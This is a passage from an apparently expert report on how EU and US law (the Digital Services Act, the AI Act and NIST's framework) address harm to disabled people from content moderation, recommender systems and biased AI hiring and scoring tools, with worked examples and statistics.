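Hutchinson, Prabhakaran and colleagues (2020), in *Social Biases in NLP Models as Barriers for Persons with Disabilities*, tested Perspective, a Google tool that scores text for toxicity from 0 to 1. They gave it short sentences that differed only in how they described a person:

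| Sentence | Toxicity score |
|---|---|
| I am a tall person. | 0.03 |
| I am a person. | 0.08 |
| I am a blind person. | 0.39 |
| I am a deaf person. | 0.44 |
| I am a person with mental illness. | 0.62 |

A platform that removed everything scoring above 0.6 would have taken down the last sentence. The test is old and used isolated sentences, and current filters may well do better on them. But the test still shows that a filter can treat the mention of a disability as a sign of abuse, probably because the two often appear together in the filter's training text.

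*Cold, Calculated, and Condescending* (Phutane, Seelam and Vashistha, 2025) compared how toxicity classifiers, large language models and 190 participants rated 200 social media comments aimed at disabled people. Each comment was scored for toxicity and ableism (prejudice against disabled people). The AI systems rated the comments as less toxic than disabled participants did, and their ratings of ableism were inconsistent. The language models' explanations of their scores lacked nuance, made wrong assumptions and came across as judgemental. Platforms should therefore be careful about letting language models write their statements of reasons for posts about disability.

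Voluntary rules on hate speech did not help much either. The EU's 2016 code on online hate speech did not formally cover hate speech about disability, because it took its definition from an EU law on racism (Griffin, 2024, *Codes of Conduct in the Digital Services Act*).

Neither study measured how often platforms wrongly remove disabled people's posts. The Commission's public database of statements of reasons cannot be used to measure this either, because Article 24(5) requires platforms to keep personal data out of it. Most platforms also do not know which of their users are disabled, and it would be worrying if they tried to find out.

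Article 40 offers a better source by letting researchers vetted by a national authority obtain internal data from very large platforms to study systemic risks. A research team could request a sample of removed posts that contain words about disability, then ask disabled people to judge whether each removal was right. Nobody would need to identify which users are disabled.

### How platforms rank posts

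Most posts that few people see were simply ranked low by the platform's recommender system, the software that decides what each user sees and in what order. Article 27 requires platforms to set out the system's main parameters in their terms, in plain language, including which criteria matter most and why. If a platform offers several ways of ordering the feed, users must be able to switch between them easily from the feed itself.

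Article 38 also requires very large platforms to offer, for each recommender system, at least one option that does not rely on profiling. The EDPB's *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2026), from the board of the EU's data protection authorities, advise platforms to present the options equally and not to nudge users towards the profiled one. While a user has the non-profiled option switched on, the platform should stop collecting data to profile her. This could matter to someone who does not want a platform to infer her disability from what she watches. But a screen reader user may never find the option if the switch for it is an unlabelled icon.

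These articles provide only general information, so a disabled video-maker whose audience suddenly shrinks can read that the platform favours "engagement" but cannot find out what happened to her own videos. Data protection law might help her more. The EDPB does not rule out that a recommender system's choice of content could count as an automated decision under Article 22 of the GDPR, notably where the consequences are serious.

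TikTok has also deliberately limited the reach of disabled users. In December 2019 the German news site netzpolitik.org reported on leaked rules requiring TikTok's moderators to restrict videos by people they thought likely to attract bullying, with disabled people among the examples. TikTok showed some of these videos only in the uploader's own country and kept others out of its recommended feed once they had reached between 6,000 and 10,000 views. The company said the policy was an early, blunt response to bullying and had since been dropped.

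A platform with such a policy might not now have to send each user a statement of reasons. Article 17 covers a demotion only if the platform considers the content illegal or contrary to its terms, and TikTok restricted these videos for a different reason. The platform would probably still breach Article 14, which requires it to disclose restrictions on what users post, and Article 27, which requires it to disclose its main ranking criteria. A very large platform would also have to address the policy in its risk assessment.

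### Risk assessments and audits

Article 34 requires very large platforms to assess the systemic risks of their services at least once a year, and before introducing features likely to have a critical impact on those risks. It lists four kinds of risk: illegal content; harm to fundamental rights; harm to civic debate, elections and public security; and harm connected with gender-based violence, public health, children or people's physical and mental well-being. Platforms must examine how their recommender and moderation systems contribute to each.

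Article 34 does not mention disability. It names seven rights in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, including the right to non-discrimination in Article 21, which lists disability as a ground of discrimination. Article 34 does not name Article 26 of the Charter, on the integration of disabled people. The seven rights are only examples, so a platform can consider Article 26 too, but nothing prompts it to.

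The same pattern runs through most of the Act, as the table shows.

| Provision | What it refers to | Possible use for a disabled person |
|---|---|---|
| Article 47 and recital 105 | Disabled people, by name | Voluntary codes on accessibility |
| Recital 102 | Accessibility, as a subject for voluntary standards | A technical standard, although Article 44 does not list the subject |
| Article 14(4) | Fundamental rights | Challenging a filter that treats words about disability as abuse |
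| Article 20(4) | Non-discriminatory handling of complaints | Challenging a complaint process that shuts her out |
| Article 26(3) | Sensitive personal data, which includes health data | Stopping platforms from using such data to target advertisements at her |
| Article 34(1)(b) | Non-discrimination, among other rights | Getting a very large platform to assess harm to disabled users |
| Recital 94 | Discrimination against people "in vulnerable situations" | Getting a very large platform to correct a biased recommender system |

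A platform's inaccessibility might itself count as a systemic risk. The UN committee on disability rights considers it discriminatory to deny disabled people access to a public or private service that is open to the public, and a court could read "non-discrimination" in Article 34 the same way. Griffin accepts that the article could extend to inequalities affecting disabled people, but she does not regard it as a clear duty to improve accessibility because she finds it too unclear what fundamental rights require of private companies. Her view seems right for now, since no court has ruled on the point.

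When a platform identifies a risk, Article 35 requires it to take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against that risk. The article gives eleven examples, such as changing the interface design and testing algorithms. Recital 90 adds that platforms should, where appropriate, involve representatives of the groups their services affect. To reduce wrongful removals, for example, a platform could ask disability organisations to review its list of banned words and test its filter on posts written by disabled people.

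Each very large platform must also pay for an independent audit every year under Article 37. The auditor checks whether the platform has met its duties under the Act, including those on statements of reasons and complaints, and gives an opinion that is positive, positive with comments or negative. Unless the opinion is wholly positive, the platform must report how it will carry out the auditor's recommendations, or justify not doing so, within a month of receiving them. Under Article 42 it must publish the audit report and its risk assessment, but can leave out confidential information.

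In principle, an auditor could test whether a screen reader user can complete the complaint form, since the form has to be user-friendly. Auditors decide whether to do this. *Soft Law, Hard Risks* (Böswald, 2025), a policy brief for the think tank interface, found no consistent way to judge the quality of these audits.

### The accessibility codes in Article 47

Article 47 is the only article of the Act that deals with accessibility for disabled people. It tells the Commission to "encourage and facilitate" codes of conduct, with the involvement of platforms, other service providers, users' organisations and civil society groups or authorities. The Commission should aim for codes that address at least three objectives:

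- Services should be perceivable, operable, understandable and robust, as in the two accessibility directives.
- Companies should explain publicly, in an accessible way, how their services meet the accessibility requirements that apply to them.
- Information, forms and measures that the Act itself requires should be easy to find, easy to understand and accessible to disabled people.

The last objective covers the whole of the blind woman's case, because the Act requires the terms, the statement of reasons, the complaint form and the information about outside dispute bodies. A good code could commit the network to sending its reasons as ordinary text and providing a complaint form that works from a keyboard, with the technical detail drawn from EN 301 549. The code would also help someone reporting a post that abuses disabled people, because Article 16 requires a form for such reports too.

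Article 47 places duties only on the Commission, not on platforms. The Commission had to encourage the development of codes by 18 February 2025 and their application by 18 August 2025, according to Prighter's *Codes of conduct for accessibility*, a compliance firm's copy of the article. Under this wording, the Commission could meet both deadlines even if the companies it encouraged did nothing, although some commentators describe them as the dates by which codes had to exist.

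No accessibility code under Article 47 appears to exist as of early December 2026. In a 2026 policy document on disability, the European Commission wrote that it "will support" efforts to make platforms more accessible, including through codes under the Act, which would be an odd way to describe a finished code. Compact's *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act* (2026) names two codes that had formally become part of the system, one on hate speech and one on disinformation. Companies may be negotiating an accessibility code without having announced it, but the target date for applying one passed more than a year ago.

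The delay probably reflects priorities, since the EU converted existing codes in the same period. The Commission and the European Board for Digital Services, which represents national regulators, endorsed the disinformation code on 13 February 2025, and it took effect under the Act on 1 July. The Commission calls it a "significant and meaningful benchmark" of compliance for the very large platforms that follow it. Platforms had written and signed that code before the Act applied, whereas an accessibility code has to be written from scratch.

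### Parliament's mandatory article

On 20 January 2022 the European Parliament voted to add an Article 19a to the Act. According to Facchinetti in *The EU Digital Services Act*, the article would have required platforms offering services in the EU to design and provide them in accordance with the European Accessibility Act's requirements. Parliament and the Council dropped the article in negotiations, and their deal of 23 April 2022 contained voluntary codes instead.

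The European Disability Forum's *Digital Services Act fails to ensure accessibility for persons with disabilities* asked legislators to reopen the deal before adopting it. The Forum accused them of a "charity-based approach" that left accessibility to companies' goodwill. It was especially concerned that disabled people who couldn't access the platforms would also lose the Act's other protections. They might be unable to report hate speech, control what algorithms recommended to them or receive information in an emergency. Disabled researchers might be unable to use the data that the Act makes available. The Forum's president, Yannis Vardakastanis, called the outcome "a major step back on our rights" in the Forum's *The Digital Services Act will create second class internet users*.

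EU law had never imposed a general accessibility duty on platforms, so this was not strictly a step back. But the Forum was right that the other protections depend on access. A blind user cannot benefit from an appeal process if she cannot submit an appeal, and the Act has no separate route for people in her position.

The Forum also argued that the deal broke the EU's commitments under the UN Convention. This argument is partly convincing. Article 21 of the Convention asks states to urge private companies that serve the public online to provide accessible information, and to encourage online media to do the same. A voluntary code arguably meets both requests. However, Article 9 requires states to ensure that private companies offering services to the public take accessibility into account, and the UN committee has called for mandatory standards with sanctions. Facchinetti concludes that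 the Act does not fully protect disabled people's rights, because it leaves accessibility to voluntary codes.

There is still a reasonable case for keeping the accessibility code voluntary. The EU already had a law on accessible digital services, the European Accessibility Act, which legislators had adopted only three years earlier and which national authorities enforce. If the Digital Services Act had imposed the same requirements on a different set of companies, a platform could have faced two regulators who disagreed about whether the same feature was accessible. If the European Accessibility Act covers too few services, legislators could amend it.

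### What the European Accessibility Act reaches on a platform

This defence of the voluntary approach works only if the European Accessibility Act covers what people do on platforms, and the Act covers only some of those activities.

| What the user is doing | Does the European Accessibility Act cover it? |
|---|---|
| Buying a kettle on an online marketplace | Yes, as online shopping |
| Sending a private message or making a video call | Generally yes, as a communications service |
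| Paying for a premium account | Probably yes, at least for signing up and paying |
| Finding and watching a broadcaster's programmes through the platform | Possibly, as access to audiovisual media |
| Reading and writing posts with a free account | Doubtful |
| Complaining about a removed post | Doubtful on a social network; more likely on a marketplace, for a customer's review |
| Reporting illegal content without an account | Probably not |
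| Viewing a photo that another user posted without a description | No, if the platform neither paid for nor controls the content |

The doubtful cases depend on the definition of online shopping, which covers services that consumers request online "with a view to concluding a consumer contract". EU consumer law now treats many free accounts as contracts because users supply their personal data in return, so opening an account on a social network could qualify. It is much less clear that everything the user does afterwards would qualify too, and a court might well decide that a category meant for online shops does not cover a dispute over a removed post.

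The European Accessibility Act therefore protects people fairly well as customers but much less well when they post content. The blind woman can probably use the network to message a friend or buy a premium account, but if it removes her post, she may have no enforceable right under that law to an accessible complaint form. The European Disability Forum warned in 2022 of a "legal gap" for providers that the law did not cover. That gap exists for social networks, and Article 19a would have closed most of it.

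### Whether a voluntary code can bind in practice

Some scholars think the word "voluntary" is misleading for very large platforms. Griffin argues that codes under the Act create obligations in practice. The risk duties in Articles 34 and 35 are so vague that joining a code may be the simplest way to show compliance. Recital 104 allows the Commission to consider a platform's unexplained refusal to join when deciding whether the platform has broken the Act. Auditors check whether signatories keep their commitments. If the Commission finds a breach, the platform's plan for fixing it can include a promise to join a code.

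Her main example is X, formerly Twitter, which left the disinformation code in 2023. Věra Jourová, then a Commission vice-president, acknowledged that the code was voluntary but said the company's compliance with EU law would now face vigorous and urgent scrutiny.

The argument is persuasive for disinformation but much weaker for accessibility, because the articles that give codes their force mostly leave out Article 47. The list of mitigation measures in Article 35 refers to codes under Article 45, the general article. Audits under Article 37 and the tasks of a platform's compliance officers cover commitments under Articles 45 and 46 (on advertising). The requirement to aim for clear performance indicators and regular reports is also in Article 45. Griffin notes that the audи provision omits Article 47 and sees no good reason for it. She warns that companies could improve their reputation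 by signing an accessibility code and then do little.

A platform that refused to join an accessibility code would also have a better excuse than X had, because disinformation falls fairly clearly within the systemic risks in Article 34, while accessibility is covered only if non-discrimination includes it.

The Commission could avoid much of this by basing a code on both articles. Article 45 allows codes on any subject that contributes to the "proper application" of the Act, with particular attention to illegal content and systemic risks. A code on accessible reporting forms, statements of reasons and complaints would fit, because these are duties under the Act that some users cannot currently benefit from. Signatories to such a code would face audits.

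### Supervision, fines and compensation

The Commission alone enforces the additional duties of very large platforms, such as those on risk assessment and audit. It shares responsibility for their other duties, including Articles 17 and 20, with the authorities of the country where the company has its main EU establishment. Those national authorities supervise smaller platforms themselves. (A separate power under the AI Act lets the AI Office supervise certain AI systems built into very large platforms.)

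Under Article 53, the blind woman can complain to the Digital Services Coordinator, the authority that leads on the Act in her country. She does not need to know which authority is responsible, because the Coordinator passes the complaint on where appropriate. A disability organisation can also complain for her if she authorises it. This may be the most practical option, since an organisation can collect similar cases and show that the problem affects more than one user.

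The maximum fine is 6% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, or €600 million for a company with a turnover of €10 billion. A company that gives investigators misleading information can be fined up to 1%. Authorities can also impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover until a company complies. Before fining a very large platform, the Commission must send it preliminary findings. The Commission can also close a case by making the company's promises binding.

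Article 54 lets users seek compensation for damage or loss caused by a breach of the Act. The woman whose post disappeared for a week would struggle to prove much loss. A disabled video-maker who lost a month's income because she could not use the appeal form would have a stronger claim, but she would need to show that the form breached the Act and that an appeal would have succeeded.

The Commission issued its first non-compliance decision under the Act in December 2025, fining X €120 million for misleading blue "verified" ticks, a deficient archive of advertisements and barriers to researchers' access to public data. It has also accepted binding commitments from TikTok on its advertisement archive and on a scheme that rewarded people for using the app. Compact reported both the fine and the commitments as signs of tougher enforcement in early 2026. None of these cases concerned accessibility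 for disabled people. A later decision based on Article 47 would be surprising, because that article imposes no duties on platforms.

A case about the reporting and complaint systems would be more promising. In October 2025 the Commission preliminarily found that Meta had breached the Act by making illegal content on Facebook and Instagram needlessly hard to report, and by not letting users explain their side or provide evidence in its complaint systems. These findings were about users in general, but they show that the Commission is willing to examine a form step by step and check whether people can use it. It could do the same for screen reader users without waiting for an accessibility code.

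## Testing AI systems for harm to disabled people

Suppose the vendor of the warehouse firm's hiring test removes every accessibility barrier. A candidate with dysarthria, a speech disorder that often accompanies cerebral palsy or follows a stroke, can now open the test, complete the puzzle and record her spoken answers. But the software mistranscribes half her words, scores the transcript and ranks her near the bottom.

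Testing against the accessibility standard EN 301 549 would not detect harm that an AI system causes disabled people when its interface works for them. The AI Act addresses such harm through rules on prohibited uses, risk, data and fundamental rights, most of which do not mention disability.

### What recent tests have found

For *Benchmarking Commercial Speech Recognition and Multimodal Large Language Models on Dysarthric Speech* (2025), Alsayegh and Masood ran 732 recordings of eight people with dysarthria through eight commercial services in September 2025. They measured the word error rate, the number of wrong, missing and added words as a share of the words spoken. For typical speech, the rate for such services is usually below 5%.

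| Severity of dysarthria | Speakers | Best service | Worst service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 2 | 0.9% | 7.6% |
| Moderate | 2 | 17.7% | 31.6% |
| Severe | 4 | 51.8% | 68.8% |

Four of the services were language models that accept audio. They did no better than ordinary speech recognition on severe dysarthria, although such models could potentially use context to guess unclear words. This was partly because OpenAI's models sometimes switched to other languages. When the researchers told GPT-4o to transcribe the English word for word, its error rate on severe dysarthria fell from 60% to 53%, so a vendor's settings can matter as well as its choice of model.

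Four people cannot represent everyone with severe dysarthria, and newer models may do better. Still, a vendor that scores spoken answers would be unwise to assume its transcripts are usable for candidates with the condition.

Software that reads CVs can react to the word "disability". *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability* (Wang, Shen and Thaler, 2026) gave 29 language models pairs of invented CVs for 177 occupations and asked which candidate to hire. Each model made 70,800 choices. Every CV stated the candidate's gender and race, and whether they reported a disability. The study varied these labels separately from the qualifications.

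Twenty of the models, like those behind most products, were instruction-tuned, meaning developers had trained them further to follow instructions and human preferences. On average, these models chose disabled candidates 6% less often than otherwise identical non-disabled ones. They chose women 13% more often than men, and Black candidates 8% more often than white ones.

The further training seems to have made things worse for disabled candidates. Wang and colleagues compared ten tuned models with their untuned versions and found that tuning had increased the disability penalty by 152%. They looked for a cause in the safety-related training data of Olmo 3, the only model family in the study whose data are fully open. Those data contained 34% less material advocating disability equality than gender equality, and 40% less than racial equality. This shortage is a plausible explanation, although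 the evidence comes from one model family.

Human employers may discriminate considerably more than these models. In earlier field experiments, employers gave disabled applicants 41% fewer positive responses than non-disabled applicants. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because an employer can reply to both applicants or neither, while the models had to pick one of two. But a firm that replaced a prejudiced recruiter with one of these models might well discriminate less.

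The 6% is also an average across models, some of which favoured disabled candidates. The models tested included GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5, which their developers have since replaced, so a vendor needs to test the model it uses. The test CVs stated disability outright, but real CVs often reveal it indirectly, for instance through a two-year gap for medical treatment.

Candidates can't fully protect themselves from bias by not disclosing a disability. *The Impact of Disability Disclosure on Fairness and Bias* (Kamruzzaman and Kim, 2025) found that language models preferred candidates who said they had no disability, even over equally qualified candidates who declined to answer.

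Some harms do not show up in selection rates. *ABLEIST* (2025), an audit of six language models across 2,820 hiring scenarios, found more tokenism and similar harms in what the models wrote about disabled candidates, and many leading safety tools failed to detect these harms. *I Am Not a Kiddo!* (2026) reports that models give less technical answers once a user discloses a disability. A claimant who mentions her disability to a council's chatbot might therefore unknowingly get a less technical answer than a claimant who does not mention one.

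### The ban on exploiting disability

Article 5(1)(b) is the AI Act's most severe provision on disability, and it has applied since 2 February 2025, as Germany's regulator notes in Bundesnetzagentur's *Prohibited practices*. The European Commission's *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*, published that month, divide the ban into four conditions, all of which must hold:

1. Someone places the AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
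2. The system exploits a vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation.
3. The objective or the effect is to materially distort the behaviour of a person with that vulnerability.
4. The distorted behaviour causes significant harm to that person or someone else, or is reasonably likely to.

There must also be a plausible causal link between the exploitation, the changed behaviour and the harm.

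The Commission interprets most of these terms broadly. A vulnerability can be cognitive, emotional or physical. Disability has the same meaning as in the European Accessibility Act, which includes long-term physical, mental, intellectual and sensory impairments. A distorting effect is enough, even if nobody intended it. The harm can be physical, psychological or financial, and harm that is minor for most people may be significant for a disabled person.

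The guidelines give three main examples involving disability:

- A therapy chatbot takes advantage of the limited intellectual capacity of people with mental disabilities to sell them expensive medical products.
- A system finds disabled women and girls online and targets them with more effective sexual grooming.
- A system that uses emotion recognition to support people with mental disabilities persuades them to buy products that promise unrealistic benefits.

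An inaccessible application does not breach the ban, because in the Commission's view it excludes disabled people without targeting their vulnerabilities. The ban also does not cover useful products such as AI-enabled prosthetics and devices for people with impaired sight or hearing.

Article 5(1)(b) would not help the candidate with dysarthria, mainly because of the third condition. The test affects how the warehouse firm behaves towards her but doesn't distort her own behaviour.

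The ban is important for manipulative products but of little use against a biased score. According to the European Commission's guidelines, accidental bias against people in poverty is not automatically exploitation. But a provider that knows its system unlawfully discriminates against them, knows that significant harm is likely and fails to correct it "should also be considered to exploit" their vulnerabilities. The same reasoning could extend to disability, so a vendor that ignored repeated complaints about dysarthria might meet the ban's second condition, but it would still not meet the third.

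### What providers must look for

The Act addresses ordinary bias mostly through the duties it places on providers of high-risk systems. These duties begin in December 2027 for new Annex III systems such as the hiring test.

Article 9(9) of the AI Act requires providers, when managing risks, to consider whether their system is likely to have an adverse impact on people under 18 and, "as appropriate", on other vulnerable groups. It does not mention disabled people, but a provider would struggle to argue that they are not a vulnerable group, since Article 5 treats disability as a source of vulnerability. The duty is weak because it only requires providers to consider the impact on them.

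Article 9(8) has more practical force because it requires the provider to test the system before sale, against metrics and thresholds set in advance. The result depends heavily on which ones the provider chooses. Suppose it decides that the software must get no more than 5% of words wrong across all candidates. If the error rate is 60% for the 1% of candidates with speech impairments and 3% for everyone else, the average is below 4% and the software passes. It would fail if the provider applied the same threshold separately to candidates with speech impairments.

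Article 10 covers the data a provider uses to train, validate and test a system. In Osborne Clarke's text, the provider must examine the data for biases that could endanger health or safety, damage fundamental rights or lead to discrimination prohibited by EU law. It must then take appropriate measures to detect, prevent and mitigate those biases. If the system does not learn from data, these rules apply only to the testing data.

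The provider's data practices must also address what the data are supposed to measure. This could be the most useful part of Article 10 for disabled people, because doubtful assumptions are easier to spot once they are written down. The hiring test's vendor would have to state its assumption that a fluent spoken answer indicates a good warehouse picker.

Article 10 of the AI Act places particular emphasis on systems whose outputs influence their future inputs. For example, if a hiring test rejects everyone with dysarthria, the firm using it never employs them. When the vendor trains the next version on the firm's successful workers, the data will include nobody with dysarthria.

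Under Article 10(3), the data must be "sufficiently representative", including of the groups on whom customers will use the system. "Sufficiently" arguably means that a vendor must collect more recordings from people with speech impairments than their share of applicants would suggest. If they make up 1% of applicants, 1% of the recordings may be too few to train or test the software.

### Why averages mislead

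Suppose the vendor checks the results for 10,000 applicants, 100 of whom have a speech impairment:

| Applicants | Number | Rejected | Rejection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a speech impairment | 100 | 40 | 40% |
| Everyone else | 9,900 | 1,980 | 20% |
| Total | 10,000 | 2,020 | 20.2% |

The tool rejects people with speech impairments twice as often as others, but this raises the overall rejection rate by only 0.2 percentage points. A vendor that monitored just the overall rate would see nothing unusual.

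The tool selects 60% of applicants with a speech impairment and 80% of the others, a ratio of 0.60 ÷ 0.80 = 0.75. US enforcement agencies generally regard a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact when they compare groups by race, sex or ethnicity. *Towards a Standard for Identifying and Managing Bias in Artificial Intelligence* (Schwartz, Vassilev and colleagues, 2022; NIST Special Publication 1270) cites this rule. The AI Act does not set a ratio.

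The comparison works here because the group has 100 people. If the tool's underlying rejection rate for them were the ordinary 20%, it would reject 40 or more by chance only about four times in a million.

Now suppose the warehouse firm checks its own records and finds only 10 applicants with a speech impairment, four of whom the tool rejected. The rate is again 40%. But if each had an independent 20% chance of rejection, the probability of four or more rejections would be:

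P(4 or more) = 1 − [P(0) + P(1) + P(2) + P(3)] = 1 − (0.107 + 0.268 + 0.302 + 0.201) ≈ 0.12

Even a tool that treated these applicants like everyone else would produce such a result about 12% of the time, so the firm could not tell whether the cause was discrimination or chance.

A stricter threshold does not solve this. The firm could investigate only after five or more rejections, which a fair tool would produce by chance about 3% of the time. But if the tool's true rejection rate for these applicants were 40%, the firm would miss the problem about 63% of the time. Finding no problem in a small group is therefore weak evidence that a tool is fair.

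The 40% can also mislead because speech impairments vary in severity. For example, 75 of the 100 people might have mild impairments, and the tool might reject 15 of them, the ordinary 20%. If the other 25 have severe impairments and it rejects them all, the total is still 40, but the tool works normally for most of the group and excludes the rest completely. Alsayegh and Masood's results show the same pattern. The service that did best on severe dysarthria had an average error rate of about 27% over all 732 recordings, which doesn't describe its performance at any level of severity.

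Splitting the group would reveal this, but each subgroup would be smaller. The vendor can compensate by combining results from many employers, provided someone has recorded which applicants are disabled.

### Disability data and Article 4a

Recording information about a person's disability is legally difficult because it is usually health data, a special category that Article 9 of the GDPR prohibits organisations from processing unless an exception applies. The definition of health data is broad. In *Lindqvist* (C-101/01), the EU's Court of Justice held in 2003 that even a mention of someone's injured foot on a website was health data.

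The AI Act has had an exception for bias testing since 2024, but only for providers of high-risk systems. The 2026 amendment moved it into a new Article 4a and extended it to deployers of high-risk systems and to providers and deployers of all other AI systems and models. It allows them to process special-category data "exceptionally", where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, under six conditions:

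- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be effective.
- Technical limits on reuse and state-of-the-art security and privacy measures, including pseudonymisation, protect the data.
- Only authorised people who are bound to confidentiality can see the data, and the organisation controls and documents their access.
- No other party receives the data or has access to them.
- The organisation deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period has ended, whichever comes first.
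- Its records explain why it strictly needed the data and why other data would not have been enough.

Article 4a already applies, so providers can prepare before their duties under Article 10 begin. It permits everyone it newly covers to use disability data to look for bias, but expressly does not oblige them to look for it. The council, for example, may choose to use this data to check whether its scoring software treats disabled claimants fairly.

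The case for the extension is that nobody can compare rejection rates for disabled and non-disabled people without knowing who is disabled. Recital 9 of the amending regulation describes bias detection as a substantial public interest, the wording of the GDPR exception on which Article 4a relies. It also notes that deployers can cause bias and that systems outside the high-risk category can do harm, such as tools that score applications for public permits or licences, which could in effect prevent some groups from using public services. A vendor's tests before sale might not detect bias that arises only from how one council uses the software.

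The privacy objection is that companies would test for discrimination by collecting the information that makes discrimination possible. Article 4a does not depend on consent. The extension also allows many more organisations to hold such records, including small employers where the same people may handle both recruitment and testing. Pseudonymisation, which replaces names with codes, gives people in small groups little protection. If a town has one deafblind applicant, her colleagues will know who she is without her name. Kamruzzaman and Kim's results give candidates another reason to be reluctant to disclose a disability, since they can lose the job if the information reaches the selection software.

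The objection is stronger for individual employers than for vendors. An employer with 10 disabled applicants would take on the risk of holding their data and, as the calculation shows, would probably learn little. A vendor can keep test data away from anyone who makes hiring decisions, and its results cover many more people.

However, the fourth condition makes it harder for vendors to combine results from different employers. Read literally, it prevents employers from sending the vendor their applicants' disability data. Employers could send totals instead, such as "10 applicants with a speech impairment, 4 rejected", if the totals did not identify anyone. Fifty such employers would give the vendor results for 500 people.

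A vendor can also do a lot of testing without using Article 4a. Wang and colleagues invented CVs, so they needed no data from real applicants. Alsayegh and Masood used an existing collection of recordings made for research. The first condition of Article 4a effectively requires organisations to consider such methods first, though invented CVs cannot show what happened to real applicants.

### Screen-out

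Screen-out is the use of a test or criterion that excludes a disabled person because of her disability, even though she can do the job. The idea comes from the Americans with Disabilities Act, the main US law against disability discrimination. It is well suited to testing AI systems because it does not require group statistics.

Most statistical bias testing in the US looks for disparate impact, where a neutral rule disproportionately harms a group. Schwartz and colleagues explain that disability claims often take a different form. A disabled person may do badly on an assessment because of her disability and lose a job opportunity as a result, regardless of what happened to anyone else. They offer this as background, not legal guidance, but it means that checking whether groups perform equally well can miss some kinds of bias.

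For the candidate with dysarthria, the vendor or the firm could ask:

- What did the system measure? It measured the content of a transcript.
- Did her disability change the measurement? It did, because the software misheard her.
- Does the job require what the system measured? A picker has to find the right boxes and may need to speak to colleagues, but she does not need speech that this software can transcribe.
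- Could she show her ability in another way? She could type her answers or talk to a person.

These answers show that the test screened her out, and they would show this even if no other disabled person had ever applied to the firm.

Removing the difference between groups does not necessarily help an individual disabled applicant, as Schwartz and colleagues also warn. Suppose the vendor adjusts its scores until the tool selects 80 of the 100 applicants with speech impairments, the same rate as for everyone else. It could do so by selecting all 75 people with mild impairments and only five of the 25 with severe ones. The ratio between the two groups' selection rates would be 1.0, but the tool would still reject 20 people because it could not process their speech. They need a different way to take the test, as a reasonable accommodation.

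People usually discover screen-out after a rejection, if at all, but a vendor can check for it while designing the system. For each thing the system measures, such as speed, eye contact or fluency, the vendor can list the disabilities that would change the measurement without changing how well someone does the job. Disabled testers would probably notice things the list omits.

The AI Act does not use the term "screen-out", but the bias examination in Article 10 covers discrimination that EU law prohibits. EU employment law prohibits apparently neutral criteria that would put people with a particular disability at a particular disadvantage, unless the employer can justify them, and it does not require statistical proof. A vendor that compared only group averages would therefore do only part of what Article 10 seems to require.

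### The fundamental rights impact assessment

Articles 9 and 10 apply to providers. Article 27 requires some deployers to assess the impact on fundamental rights before they first use a high-risk system. It applies to:

- public bodies, and private companies that provide public services, when they use any Annex III system except one for critical infrastructure
- any organisation that uses an Annex III system to assess people's creditworthiness, or to assess risks and set prices for life and health insurance.

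The council must therefore assess its benefit-scoring software, and a bank must assess its credit-scoring software. The private warehouse firm does not have to assess its hiring test, but a council using the same test would have to.

The assessment has six parts. The right-hand column shows what a council that took disability seriously might write.

| Required content | Possible entry for the benefit-scoring software |
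|---|---|
| How the deployer will use the system | Software scores each housing benefit claim, and a caseworker decides |
| For how long and how often | Every new claim for three years |
| The people and groups likely to be affected | All claimants, including people who receive payments for personal care and people with intellectual disabilities who may misread the form |
| Specific risks of harm to them, taking account of the provider's instructions | The software may treat care payments as undeclared income, or an error on the form as a sign of fraud |
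| How people will oversee the system | A trained caseworker checks the evidence before refusing any claim that involves disability-related costs |
| What the deployer will do if the risks materialise, including internal governance and complaints | A named manager can suspend scoring, and claimants can complain by phone, online or in person |

The first two risks in the table are examples of screen-out applied to benefits. The council could identify them without statistics by following a few typical claims through the process.

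A less careful council could do much less and still comply with Article 27. The article does not mention disability, so the council might describe the affected group simply as "claimants". Nor does it require the council to test the software. The council must take account of the vendor's instructions, but these may not cover disabled claimants. Article 27 does not forbid the council from using the software if it finds a serious risk, though other laws may.

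The council can reuse an earlier assessment in similar cases, or rely on one done by the vendor. It must update the assessment if it thinks any part is out of date. It must also send the results to the market surveillance authority, using a questionnaire that the AI Office must develop. Since the 2026 amendment, it can also refer to or copy the relevant parts of its data protection impact assessment, a similar exercise under the GDPR. This saves work, but staff who wrote that document thinking about data security may not have asked whether the form confuses people with intellectual disabilities.

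Disabled claimants could tell a council how software that scores their claims might harm them. Article 27 of the AI Act does not require the council to consult anyone, but recital 96 suggests that deployers, particularly in the public sector, could involve representatives of the groups likely to be affected. A local disability organisation could review the council's list of risks in an afternoon, before the software scores any claims.

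## NIST's voluntary framework and the US laws that can give it force

No US federal law requires companies to test an AI hiring tool for bias before they sell it, as the AI Act soon will in the EU. NIST's AI Risk Management Framework recommends much of the same work, but it is voluntary. The main US disability laws predate such tools by decades and do not mention AI, but disabled people can enforce them in court.

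Suppose an American insurer with 400 employees is recruiting claims assessors, who work mostly in writing. Applicants record video answers to five questions. Software transcribes the answers, scores the applicants on "communication" and ranks them. One applicant is deaf and speaks with an accent that causes the software to transcribe their answers badly.

### Seven characteristics and four functions

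The first part of the framework describes trustworthy AI. NIST lists seven characteristics, each of which would mean something definite for the interview tool:

- Valid and reliable: the score consistently measures something that matters for the job.
- Safe: the tool does not endanger life, health or property.
- Secure and resilient: outsiders cannot steal the videos or tamper with the scores.
- Accountable and transparent: applicants can find out that software scored them, and someone answers for the result.
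- Explainable and interpretable: the insurer can describe how the tool produced a score and what the score means.
- Privacy-enhanced: the tool does not collect or infer more about applicants than it needs.
- Fair, with harmful bias managed: the tool does not put some groups at an unjustified disadvantage.

These characteristics can conflict. NIST warns that when data are sparse, privacy-protecting techniques can reduce accuracy and so affect judgements about fairness. Data on disabled applicants are nearly always sparse, so the insurer could easily face this conflict. According to NIST, analysis can reveal such a tradeoff but cannot settle what to do about it.

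NIST also divides bias into three kinds, none of which requires prejudice. In the example, the speech recogniser may have been trained on speech from very few deaf people, which is a statistical bias. A recruiter who takes a low score as proof of poor communication shows a human-cognitive bias. A hiring process that assumes everyone can hear the questions has a systemic bias.

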